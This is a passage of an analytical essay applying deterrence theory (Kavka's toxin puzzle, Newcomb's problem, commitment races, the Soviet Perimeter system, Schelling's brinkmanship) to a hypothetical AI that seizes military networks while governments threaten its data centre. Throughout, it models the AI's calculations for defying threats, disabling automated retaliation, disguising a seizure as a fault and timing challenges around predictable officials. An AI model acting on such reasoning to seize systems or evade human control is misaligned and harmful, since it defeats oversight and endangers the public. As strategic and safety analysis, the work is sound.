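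A million dollars is worth a day's illness to you, so you would gladly drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change which. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You can work this out before midnight, so if you are rational you expect not to drink, and then you don't intend to. Forming the intention now and planning to drop it after midnight also fails, because a person with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract excludes hypnotists and outside incentives, such as signing a document that gives away all your money if you don't drink. Such an incentive would work the way an audience cost does, by giving you a new reason to act.

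Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain situation, and that they rest on reasons for the act itself. A reward for having an intention is not a reason to carry it out, so people can't form an intention because they would be paid for it, just as they can't form a belief that way. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) modeled the offer mathematically and ran into the same obstacle, because a rational player could not follow the model's recommended course of action.

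The billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle pays for the intention alone, so someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin keeps the million even if they change their mind the next morning. The AI, however, predicts what the government will do. If it foresees that the government will sincerely intend to retaliate but change its mind after the seizure, it will go ahead. To deter it, the government needs a disposition to retaliate that will persist even when it reconsiders.

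### Gauthier and his critics

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that second thoughts of this kind are a mistake. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) explains his reasoning that if intending to retaliate gives the threatener the best expected result, the intention is rational, and if the intention is rational, so is the retaliation. Suppose the government loses 20 if there is a seizure and it doesn't retaliate, and 100 if it does, and that the threat cuts the chance of a seizure from 90% to 10%. Making the threat then reduces its expected loss from 18 to 10. Gauthier held in 1984 that if the seizure happened anyway, a government that had adopted this policy should still retaliate and lose the 100.

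In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis accepted that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate, but denied that this makes it right to retaliate, because the two are different acts done at different times. He also raised a difficulty for his own view. Implanting an intention means implanting a desire that will motivate you to carry it out, so retaliating would satisfy a desire you really have. Lewis replied that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what you want.

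Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected on strategic grounds that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior arrangement ensured retaliation. Otherwise, they thought, the threat was empty and invited attack. In the example, the chance of a seizure falls to 10% only if the AI believes the government will follow through. The AI therefore needs to know which of Gauthier and Lewis the cabinet would agree with on the day, not which of them is right, because a cabinet that agreed with Lewis would back down.

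Gauthier later changed his mind about threats, though not about the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Someone who drinks the toxin is ill for a day but a million dollars richer, so drinking is rational. A farmer who keeps a promise to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own is also better off. But a government that carries out a failed threat loses 100, when it would have lost only 20 by making no threat. Carrying out a failed threat would therefore usually be irrational, and a rational government, knowing this, could not sincerely make the threat.

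Gauthier makes an exception for general policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may lose money in one price war but still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose a government's policy has prevented ten seizures worth 20 each and then fails once. With the policy the government loses 100, and without it the government would have lost 220, so it can rationally retaliate. But Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, because carrying one out would lose more than the policy had ever gained. If retaliating meant losing 1,000, this government would back down. An AI that knew the government reasoned this way could ignore its largest threats.

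Lewis doubted that real nuclear deterrence involves the paradox. He argued that after an attack, no commander could know that retaliation was useless. The commander wouldn't know how much of the country was left or how many weapons the enemy still had, and a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. This makes the threat more credible, because a forecaster would expect such a commander to see some point in striking. Bombing the data centre would also have some point, since losing it would weaken the AI in any later dispute. If weakening the AI were worth more than 80 to the government, the government would be better off retaliating, and there would be no puzzle. The hard case is retaliation that everyone can see is pointless, such as bombing the building after the AI has moved its operations elsewhere.

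### Anger

Some people are like Kavka's vengeful agent, and the economist Robert Frank thinks there are good reasons why. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he imagines someone who owns a $200 briefcase that a thief wants. Taking the thief to court would recover the briefcase but cost the owner $300 in lost earnings. The thief will steal it if he knows that the owner weighs the costs, but not if he knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway. The angry owner therefore keeps the briefcase and doesn't lose any earnings.

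For this to work, the anger has to be real. Someone who only saw the advantages of seeming angry would reconsider after the theft, when retaliation would no longer help. Other people also have to recognise the anger, and Frank points to facial expressions and other signs that are hard to fake. Thieves sometimes misread these signs and rob a bad-tempered owner anyway. An accurate predictor should make this mistake less often.

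People do seem disposed to retaliate even when it no longer helps them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject offers of less than about a fifth of the money, even if they will never meet the proposer. They give up money to punish someone, with no prospect of getting anything back. McDermott and two colleagues argued in 2017 that the same desire for revenge helps make nuclear retaliation believable.

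It would be unwise to assume that people would be as vengeful towards an AI as towards a human enemy. Alan Sanfey and his colleagues found in 2003 that players rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a person. However, that computer had no goals and had hurt nobody, and a military AI that had killed people might provoke much more anger.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a vengeful government would be rational. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes the view that a genuinely rational agent can't have senseless revenge among its ends. Lewis was more sympathetic to vengefulness because he thought it inseparable from love of one's country. He still refused to excuse nuclear retaliation, most of whose victims would have had no say in the attack. The same objection would apply to bombing a data centre in the middle of a city.

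### Newcomb's problem

Frank's hothead does well because others can foresee the anger. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, isolates this effect. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind.

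People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But by the time you choose, the predictor has already left, and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. In *Examining boxing and toxin*, Laurence Goldstein (2003) describes the player as tormented because she wants to have the temperament of someone who takes one box and then to lose it, without having planned to, when she chooses. He finds the same torment in the toxin puzzle.

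Yielding to the AI is like taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It is the better choice once the AI has made a challenge, but the governments that would yield are the ones that get challenged. Let a be the chance that the AI correctly predicts whether a challenged government would retaliate or yield. Let V now be the loss from yielding, and R the total loss from a challenge followed by retaliation. Suppose the AI challenges only the governments it expects to yield.

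A government that would retaliate faces a challenge only when the AI gets it wrong, so it loses (1 − a)R on average. A government that would yield faces one whenever the AI gets it right, so it loses aV. The disposition to retaliate does better when (1 − a)R < aV, or

R/V < a/(1 − a).

In the opening example, V is 20 and R is 100, so R/V is 5.

| AI's accuracy | a/(1 − a) | Average loss if the government would retaliate | Average loss if it would yield |
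|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 40 | 12 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 19.8 |

The two dispositions do equally well at an accuracy of about 83%. For the briefcase, R/V is 300/200, or 1.5, so an owner does better with a bad temper when thieves judge owners correctly more than 60% of the time.

More accurate prediction therefore makes real resolve more worthwhile and bluffing less so. If the AI is 99% accurate, a government does better on average by being willing to retaliate even when it would lose up to 99 times the value of what it is defending. But if R is the destruction of the country, a government that faces such an AI in a hundred separate crises should expect one catastrophe, and it may reasonably prefer to lose V ninety-nine times.

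The result also requires the AI to be accurate about resolved governments. Suppose four governments in five would yield, and the AI assumes that all of them would. It is right 80% of the time, but it challenges every resolved government, each of which loses R. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction with an imaginary lesion that causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Giving up smoking would not remove the lesion, because the smoker's decision has no effect on it. An AI that forecasts only from governments' average record is closer to the lesion than to Newcomb's predictor, because a government's resolve does not change the forecast or deter the AI.

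Newcomb's player doesn't know whether the opaque box is full, but a government deciding whether to retaliate knows that its resolve has failed to deter the AI, because the AI has already challenged it. Retaliating is then like leaving the $1,000 behind after seeing that the opaque box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box. Causal decision theory, which Lewis defended, tells an agent to compare what each act would cause from now on, and so to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory, which tells the agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. An accurate predictor has a model of that procedure, so the model's output matches the agent's, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to a sum. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points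 out that this matters beyond puzzles, because opponents in game theory commonly model each other.

One of their cases closely resembles a military challenge. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Under functional decision theory, the victim refuses even after the demand has arrived, because a perfect predictor would never have sent it to someone who refuses. If the predictor is imperfect, the formula above applies with R/V equal to 1,000, so refusing is better for the victim only if the blackmailer's predictions are right more than about 99.9% of the time.

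Defenders of taking both boxes reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what people choose, and that anyone can choose one box. The practical question for a government is whether it can be relied on to retaliate under attack, even when retaliation would no longer help.

### Can a government choose to be vengeful?

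Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their agents need no binding commitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. A cabinet can't do this, because its members formed their dispositions long before they took office and may not know whether they would retaliate.

British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision in the 1960s if Harold Wilson could not, said that he would not have retaliated. Soviet planners presumably couldn't tell that the two men would decide differently. A predictor might have been able to, and Britain's threat would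 then have been much more credible with Callaghan deciding than with Healey.

Voters and parties can still choose people like Callaghan over people like Healey, and leaders can appoint commanders who are eager to punish. This is Kavka's idea of handing the decision to someone else, and it seems more realistic than re-educating a prime minister. Governments may not need to create vengefulness. Kavka notes that a defender who already intends to retaliate may be wrong to reform, and Lewis thought people were more likely to neglect their moral improvement than to corrupt themselves on purpose.

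However, a vengeful leader is vengeful in every dispute, including those with opponents who predict badly. For the leader in the table, vengefulness reduces the average loss from 19.8 to 1 against the AI with 99% accuracy, but raises it from 12 to 40 against a rival state that is right 60% of the time. Like a pledge, the disposition may also end when the leader leaves office.

### An AI that ignores threats

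The AI can reason about its own dispositions in the same way. If governments become vengeful only because they expect the AI to give in, it can remove that reason by never giving in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion, and Gauthier suggests that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting threats. He also thinks that threats might have no place among fully rational people.

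But this policy works only if governments can predict the AI. In the original example, the AI gains 10 from an unanswered seizure and loses 90 if the governments answer it. Compared with seizing the network freely, the AI is 10 worse off if it gives in to a threat and 100 worse off if it resists and the governments retaliate. If governments commit themselves to retaliate only when they expect the AI to give in, the AI is in the position that the government was in before, with R/V equal to 10. Resisting is then better for the AI only if governments predict its policy correctly more than about 91% of the time.

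Governments are unlikely to understand an AI nearly that well. If they don't notice that it ignores threats, they will keep making threats and carrying them out, and the AI will lose its data centre. Announcing its policy would not be enough, so the AI could try to prove it by ignoring an early threat and accepting the damage, or by letting governments inspect how it makes decisions.

The policy also has no effect on governments that would retaliate whatever the AI did. If they consider destroying the data centre worthwhile in itself, they will do it even to an opponent that never gives in, so the AI gains nothing by ignoring their threat. The same is true of governments that would strike out of anger. On Frank's account, people feel anger partly because it worked on earlier opponents, so an AI might classify it as a kind of extortion. But human nature will not change in response to the AI's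 policy, at least not in time to help the AI. The policy most weakens threats that a calculating government adopts for their effect and would otherwise not want to carry out.

### Commitment races

If each side would give in to a commitment that the other had already made, each has a reason to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for consequentialists, by which it means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone's malicious behaviour created those options. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in and usually give in to credible threats themselves.

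Suppose again that the AI and a resolved state are dividing 100 units and each expects 40 from a war. If the state irrevocably commits to demanding 59, the AI does better by accepting the remaining 41 than by fighting. If the AI commits first, it gets 59 instead. If both commit to demanding 59 before either knows what the other has done, their demands add up to 118, so they fight and expect 40 each, although an even split would have given each of them 50.

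Being good at prediction can put the AI at a disadvantage in this race. If the state commits without being able to predict the AI, and the AI foresees this and chooses its best response, the state gets 59 and the AI gets 41. The AI can avoid this by fixing its own policy before it predicts what the state will do, but it then risks a war that it could have foreseen. Kokotajlo warns that committing too soon can be disastrous, and that this may happen when people build AI systems and let them modify themselves.

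Commitments can also prevent conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes AIs that could promise to cooperate if and only if the other side had made the same promise, perhaps by deploying agents bound to instructions that others can audit. It also warns that the same abilities might let several parties lock in incompatible demands. If the AI and the state each promised to accept 50 on the condition that the other did too, they would avoid the war, but each would have to check that the other was bound by its promise. The AI could do this by predicting the state, while the state would need to audit the AI and finish before either side committed to something else.

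## Automatic retaliation and threats left to chance

A government that expects to back down after an attack can try to arrange retaliation so that it has no decision left to make. It can hand the decision to a machine or to an officer who is more willing to strike, or it can start something dangerous that neither side fully controls. In the earlier example, the AI seizes a network worth 20 to the government, and bombing the data centre in return raises the government's loss from 20 to 100. If a machine launches the bombers as soon as the AI takes the network, officials have no chance to hold back to avoid the larger loss.

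### The Soviet Perimeter system

The best-known system of this kind is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed late in the Cold War. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws on memoirs, interviews and the few existing documents to give a more careful account than the popular ones, which describe a doomsday machine that could launch the Soviet missile force by itself.

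In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the country's leaders could send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even after those the leaders could decide not to respond. Perimeter was for cases where the attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. The preliminary command allowed a reserve command post to order a launch once its crew had confirmed the explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the central command post. Rockets carrying radio transmitters would then send the order to the missile silos, bypassing the commanders in between.

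Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had, but that someone would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a 2009 Wired article that also leaves the decision to a person. According to that article, a machine checks the sensors and communication links, then passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes one man in a bunker with a launch button, but it relies on the same article.

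Blair, who had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, gave the main contrary account in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). He wrote that the system needed only a small team for certain mechanical steps and was otherwise entirely automatic. He described an exercise on 13 November 1984 in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. The exercise is good evidence that an order could reach a missile without the local crew, but much weaker evidence about whether a person or a machine would have given the order in a war. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that researchers still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, though in most accounts it transfers authority to human commanders.

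Some Soviet officials wanted a fully automatic system. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for automatic retaliation that the leaders would switch on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". According to Podvig, the idea never won enough support among the leaders, and the Soviet Union never operated its forces this way.

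Perimeter was therefore designed to ensure retaliation if the leaders were dead. The governments threatening the data centre have a different problem, because their leaders will be alive after the seizure and may not want to strike. Belyakov's proposal is closer to what they would need, but Soviet leaders, who had much more at stake, rejected it.

Leaders can also pass the decision to subordinates. Blair says that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This authority, too, was meant for cases where leaders could not be reached. A cabinet that wanted to use delegation to overcome its own reluctance would have to let a commander bomb the data centre while the cabinet could still be reached, and then not intervene. The commander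 might also hesitate. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile force. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake.

### The Estonia experiments

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They argue that a computer will carry out a suicidal strike unless its programmers tell it not to, so handing it the launch decision commits a leader more firmly than a public pledge could.

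The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin has publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked with missiles or strike aircraft, and said whether they would support such an attack.

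In the first study, the automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the effect, because a real system could well include an override. For the second study they removed that sentence and the matching sentence about Putin, and used the shorter wording again with Members of Parliament. Because they could recruit only 117 MPs, they showed each MP both versions, in random order.

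| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Did automation raise the estimated chance of nuclear use? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the estimated chance of an accident? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

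In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for general readers. They report there that the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose by over 13 points. This figure presumably comes from the second study, since they describe a sample of more than 1,000.

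The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, and so tried to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. Neither reason would apply to an AI that forecasts accurately and has no voters.

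The answers about accidents also complicate the public results. An automatic system that may fire by mistake conflicts with Schelling's condition that the target must expect to be safe if it holds back. In the earlier nuclear case, the target has 10 to gain and 990 to lose. If automation adds 12 points to the chance of disaster whether or not the target crosses the line, crossing becomes worse by 120 and holding back becomes worse by 118.8, so automation gives the target hardly any more reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might lead the target to give way. That makes sense if giving way would persuade Russia to switch the system off, which some participants may have assumed.

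The participants in these studies were all human, and none of them had to find out whether the machine was really running. An AI would have to find this out, and it would be good at predicting the part that depends on people.

### What a predictor would look for

A government that claims to have an automatic system may be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that governments are very unlikely to share the source code, in case an enemy finds a weakness in it, and that leaders dislike giving up control over such important decisions. A false claim could bring the advantages of automation without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim might still influence an opponent who saw a reasonable chance that it was true.

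Suppose an ordinary opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the governments have installed the system, an 80% chance that they would then leave it on, a 40% chance that nobody would override it, and a 90% chance that it would work. Together these give a 14% chance of retaliation, which is above the 10% threshold in the opening example. The predictor can improve on the first three estimates because they depend on what people decide. If it foresees that the cabinet will override the system, it puts the chance of retaliation at zero and takes the network. If it knows that the system is on and that nobody could stop it in time, it puts the chance at 90%.

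Governments that really do bind themselves to retaliate would benefit from facing an AI that can predict it, because they would not have to publish their code or stage a demonstration. Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary, but even that might be unnecessary if the AI could infer what they had done.

But they would have to give up the override, or make it too slow to stop the retaliation. If officials can still stop the machine after the seizure, they face the same choice as before, between losing 20 and losing 100, and the AI will expect them to stop it.

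The AI would also have reason to doubt that leaders would automate retaliation. Horowitz argues that the more confident nuclear states are that their forces would survive a first strike, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI. Governments with several ways of hitting the data centre similarly have little military need to automate the strike. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to be more tempting to a government that is losing a war, and its claim to have automated to be more believable if it is an autocracy that distrusts its own military, so a predictor might look for those conditions. They also note that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that Russia has not. These commitments do not cover an automatic strike on a data centre with conventional bombs.

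### False alarms and interference

A machine that waits ten minutes for officials to catch a false alarm also gives the cabinet ten minutes to lose its nerve and call off a justified strike. Without the delay, the machine will act on false alarms.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no visual confirmation, doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few missiles, and reported a false alarm. Investigators reportedly blamed software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Schwartz and Horowitz write that a different report from Petrov could have led to immediate retaliation. Podvig thinks this danger is somewhat exaggerated. On his account, the first alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, and the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary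 command and then waited for explosions.

He describes several other errors. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar station to a visiting party official ran its computer in training mode. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command centre, and another centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. American officers had similar problems. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that at some American centres, one display showed duty officers direct data from some of the sensors and another showed a central analysis of all of them, so they could notice when the two disagreed.

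An automatic system has to be more reliable the more damage a mistake would do. Suppose that without the system the AI would certainly take the network, which is worth 20 to the government, and that with the system the AI holds back. A mistaken strike on the data centre would provoke the AI's drones into doing 80 of damage. The system is worth having as long as the chance of a mistake over the same period is below 20/80, or 25%. If a mistake would start a nuclear war that did 20,000 of damage to the government, the limit falls to 0.1%. According to Podvig, Soviet designers held their command system to a far stricter standard. They wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

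The Soviet Union reduced the danger by waiting for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The governments threatening the data centre have no equally clear sign. If a network stops responding, the AI may have seized it, or there may be a power cut or a software fault, and the AI would have a strong reason to make a seizure look like a fault.

The AI might also interfere with the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could use an automated nuclear system to start a war between their enemies, or disable it so that it failed to retaliate. An AI that had already taken over military networks would be well placed to do either. If it had a 90% chance of disabling a system that would otherwise work 90% of the time, the chance of retaliation would fall to 9%, just below the threshold. The governments might not discover that the system had been disabled until they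 needed it. A cabinet can also be deceived, but its members can ask questions when something looks wrong.

### Schelling's slope

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how a leader could threaten a disaster that no leader would choose to cause. He described threats that leave something to chance, where the threatener does not fully control whether the disaster happens. A government might send troops into a disputed city or order its ships to block another country's. War could then start through an accident, a panic or a subordinate's decision, even though neither government wanted it. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the drop. People can stand on the slope but risk slipping, and in brinkmanship one side goes out onto it with an opponent who will fall too.

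The Cuban missile crisis had dangers of this kind. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed several days earlier to attack the missile site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back. Someone who could read both Kennedy and Khrushchev perfectly might have foreseen Kennedy's restraint, but would not have learned from either man that the plane would be shot down.

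With 10 to gain and 990 to lose, the AI holds back at any risk above 1%, as in the earlier nuclear example. Suppose the government would also lose 1,000 in the disaster. No cabinet would deliberately accept that over a network worth 20, and the AI would know it. But the government would lose only 10 on average by taking a step that creates a 1% chance of the disaster. A leader who would lose 15 by breaking a public pledge would rather take that step than back down, which makes the threat believable.

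If the AI holds back, the governments never have to take the dangerous step. The risk becomes real when the threat fails, or when they create the danger first in order to make the AI withdraw. A 1% risk run once will probably do no harm, but over 100 such confrontations the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A single crisis can produce the same figure if it carries a 1% risk every day and lasts 100 days.

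### Powell's contest of risks

Robert Powell built formal models of brinkmanship in the 1980s and developed them in his book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In the basic version, two states take turns. On its turn, a state can give up, launch a deliberate attack, or stay in the contest by raising the risk that events get out of control. If it raises the risk, chance determines whether disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the other state faces the same choice. The greatest risk a state would run rather than give up is a measure of its resolve.

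With the figures above, the AI will accept a risk of disaster of up to 1%. The government loses 20 by giving up and 1,000 in a disaster, so it will accept a risk of up to 2%. If the AI knows this, it expects the government to outlast it, so it leaves the network alone.

Now suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 4,000 for the government. It would give up once the risk reached 0.5%. An AI that knew this could take the network, accept a 0.5% risk and expect to gain 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = 5. Leaving something to chance does not help this government, because people still decide how much risk to accept, and the AI can predict when they will stop.

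When both states in Powell's model know each other's limits, there is no dangerous contest, because the less resolute state gives way at the start or never makes a challenge. When they are uncertain, both may raise the risk to find out who will give up first, and the more resolute state sometimes loses because it overestimates its opponent's resolve. A predictor would remove only half of this uncertainty. If the government didn't know whether the AI's limit was 1% or 5%, it might keep raising the risk against an AI that knew exactly when the government would quit and was prepared to wait.

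### People and random devices

Governments can also introduce chance deliberately. Suppose they connect their automatic system to a device that measures radioactive decay, so that each seizure has a 20% chance of triggering a strike. Even if the AI knows what every minister is thinking, it still has to put the chance of retaliation at 20%, which is above its 10% threshold.

A machine that always retaliated would deter the AI as well, but it would do more damage when something went wrong. Schelling observed in the same book that a threat can be larger than necessary, and that a threatener can reduce it by making it only probable that the threat will be carried out. The AI's response to a strike would add 80 to the government's losses, so a 20% chance of a strike adds 16 on average if the AI seizes the network anyway. If every false alarm also passes through the device, four out of five will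 do no harm.

The device has to retaliate automatically. If it only signals the leader to strike, the leader must still decide whether to do it. If the AI thinks there is a 25% chance that the leader would, the chance of retaliation is 20% × 25% = 5%, which is too low to stop the AI from taking the network. A random threat against this opponent therefore also requires delegating the decision to a machine, which raises the same doubts about whether leaders would really install the system and leave it alone. An AI that read people well might also discover that a nervous cabinet had announced odds of 20% but secretly set the device to 2%.

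Much of what people call chance only seems random because they lack information. A government might count on the possibility that a pilot will panic or a radar will fail, but an AI with better information could tell that the pilot is calm and the radar works, and challenge the government when an accident is unlikely. Ordinary computer programs calculate their random numbers from a starting value, and anyone who obtains that value can calculate them too. Physical processes such as radioactive decay are much better sources of randomness because, as far as physicists know, no one can predict when a particular atom will decay.

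A duty rota can also introduce chance. Suppose three of ten officers would order the strike, and the government draws lots each night to decide who is on duty. An AI that can predict what each officer would do but doesn't know the result of the draw puts the chance of retaliation at 30%. If it learns the result, it can wait until one of the other seven is on duty.

### The madman strategy

Leaders sometimes try to frighten opponents by seeming unpredictable. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled in a 1978 memoir that Nixon called this his madman theory and wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert that Soviet intelligence would notice, apparently hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make concessions. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in a 2003 article and found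 no sign that the alert worked.

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguished leaders who seem to care to an extreme degree about something from leaders who seem unable to weigh consequences at all. She also distinguished madness that others see as limited to one situation from madness they see as part of the leader's character. From the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that extreme preferences in a particular situation help a leader most. Her statistical study *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) found that a reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges in general. It sometimes hurts in a crisis too, though it may help under certain conditions.

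Schwartz obtained somewhat more favourable results in the five survey experiments of *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). Leaders who seemed mad had a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign opponents but lost support at home. Together, these studies of how people judge other people suggest that the strategy occasionally helps and is often a liability.

An AI that could tell a leader was only pretending to be mad would ignore the pretence. A leader who really was erratic would be harder to dismiss, but the AI might still predict the leader's outbursts. Outbursts have causes, such as exhaustion, humiliation or the absence of a particular adviser, and the AI might recognise these causes before the leader's own staff did.

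Whatever the AI couldn't predict would work like a random device with badly chosen odds. Suppose an erratic leader would bomb the data centre 30% of the time if the AI seized the network and 25% of the time if it didn't. An AI that gains 10 from an unanswered seizure and loses 90 in a strike would seize the network, because it would hold back only if the chance of a strike after a seizure were above 32.5%. The device that strikes after only 20% of seizures would deter the same AI, because it never strikes unless the AI seizes the network.

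## Divided governments and slow decisions

Several governments are threatening the data centre, so the AI has to predict what they will do together. That depends on how resolved each one is, but also on who can veto a strike, who can act alone, and who has to be persuaded first.

Suppose a strike would do each of five governments the same harm, and that they would accept up to 60, 50, 40, 30 and 5 units of it. The most harm the group will accept depends on how many governments must consent, not on the average of 37. If all five must consent, the limit is 5, because the least resolved government can block a strike that would do more harm. If three votes are enough, the limit is 40. If any government may strike alone, it is 60.

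### Vetoes and volunteers

Now suppose that each government is 80% likely to agree to a strike and that each decides independently. If all five must consent, the chance of a strike is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If each may act alone, there is no strike only when all five decline, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%.

Real governments read the same intelligence and watch one another. Suppose four of the five wait for the first to decide, perhaps because it owns most of the bombers. Each of the four agrees 95% of the time if the first agrees, and 20% of the time if the first refuses. Each is still 80% likely to agree overall, but the chance of a strike changes.

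| Rule | Governments decide independently | Four follow the first | All five always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 33% | 65% | 80% |
| Three must agree | 94% | 81% | 80% |
| Any one may act | 99.97% | 92% | 80% |

Correlation between the five governments' decisions makes a strike more likely when each government has a veto and less likely when any one of them may act alone. It also makes the first government more important to the AI than the other four.

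In the opening example, the AI holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 10%, so even a 33% chance would deter it. Unanimous agreement is less likely in larger groups where each member has a veto. If eleven governments decided independently and each had an 80% chance of agreeing, they would all agree only 9% of the time. NATO has 32 members and decides by consensus. If each member decided independently and had a 95% chance of agreeing, they would all agree 19% of the time.

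An AI that could predict each government's decision would do better than these averages. Suppose 80% of governments would agree to a strike and the AI knows which. About 67% of groups of five contain at least one government that would refuse. If every government has a veto, the AI can ignore a group's threat as soon as it finds one such government, without knowing anything about the other four. If any government may act alone, the AI can ignore the threat only when it is sure that all five would hold back, which is true of about one group in 3,000.

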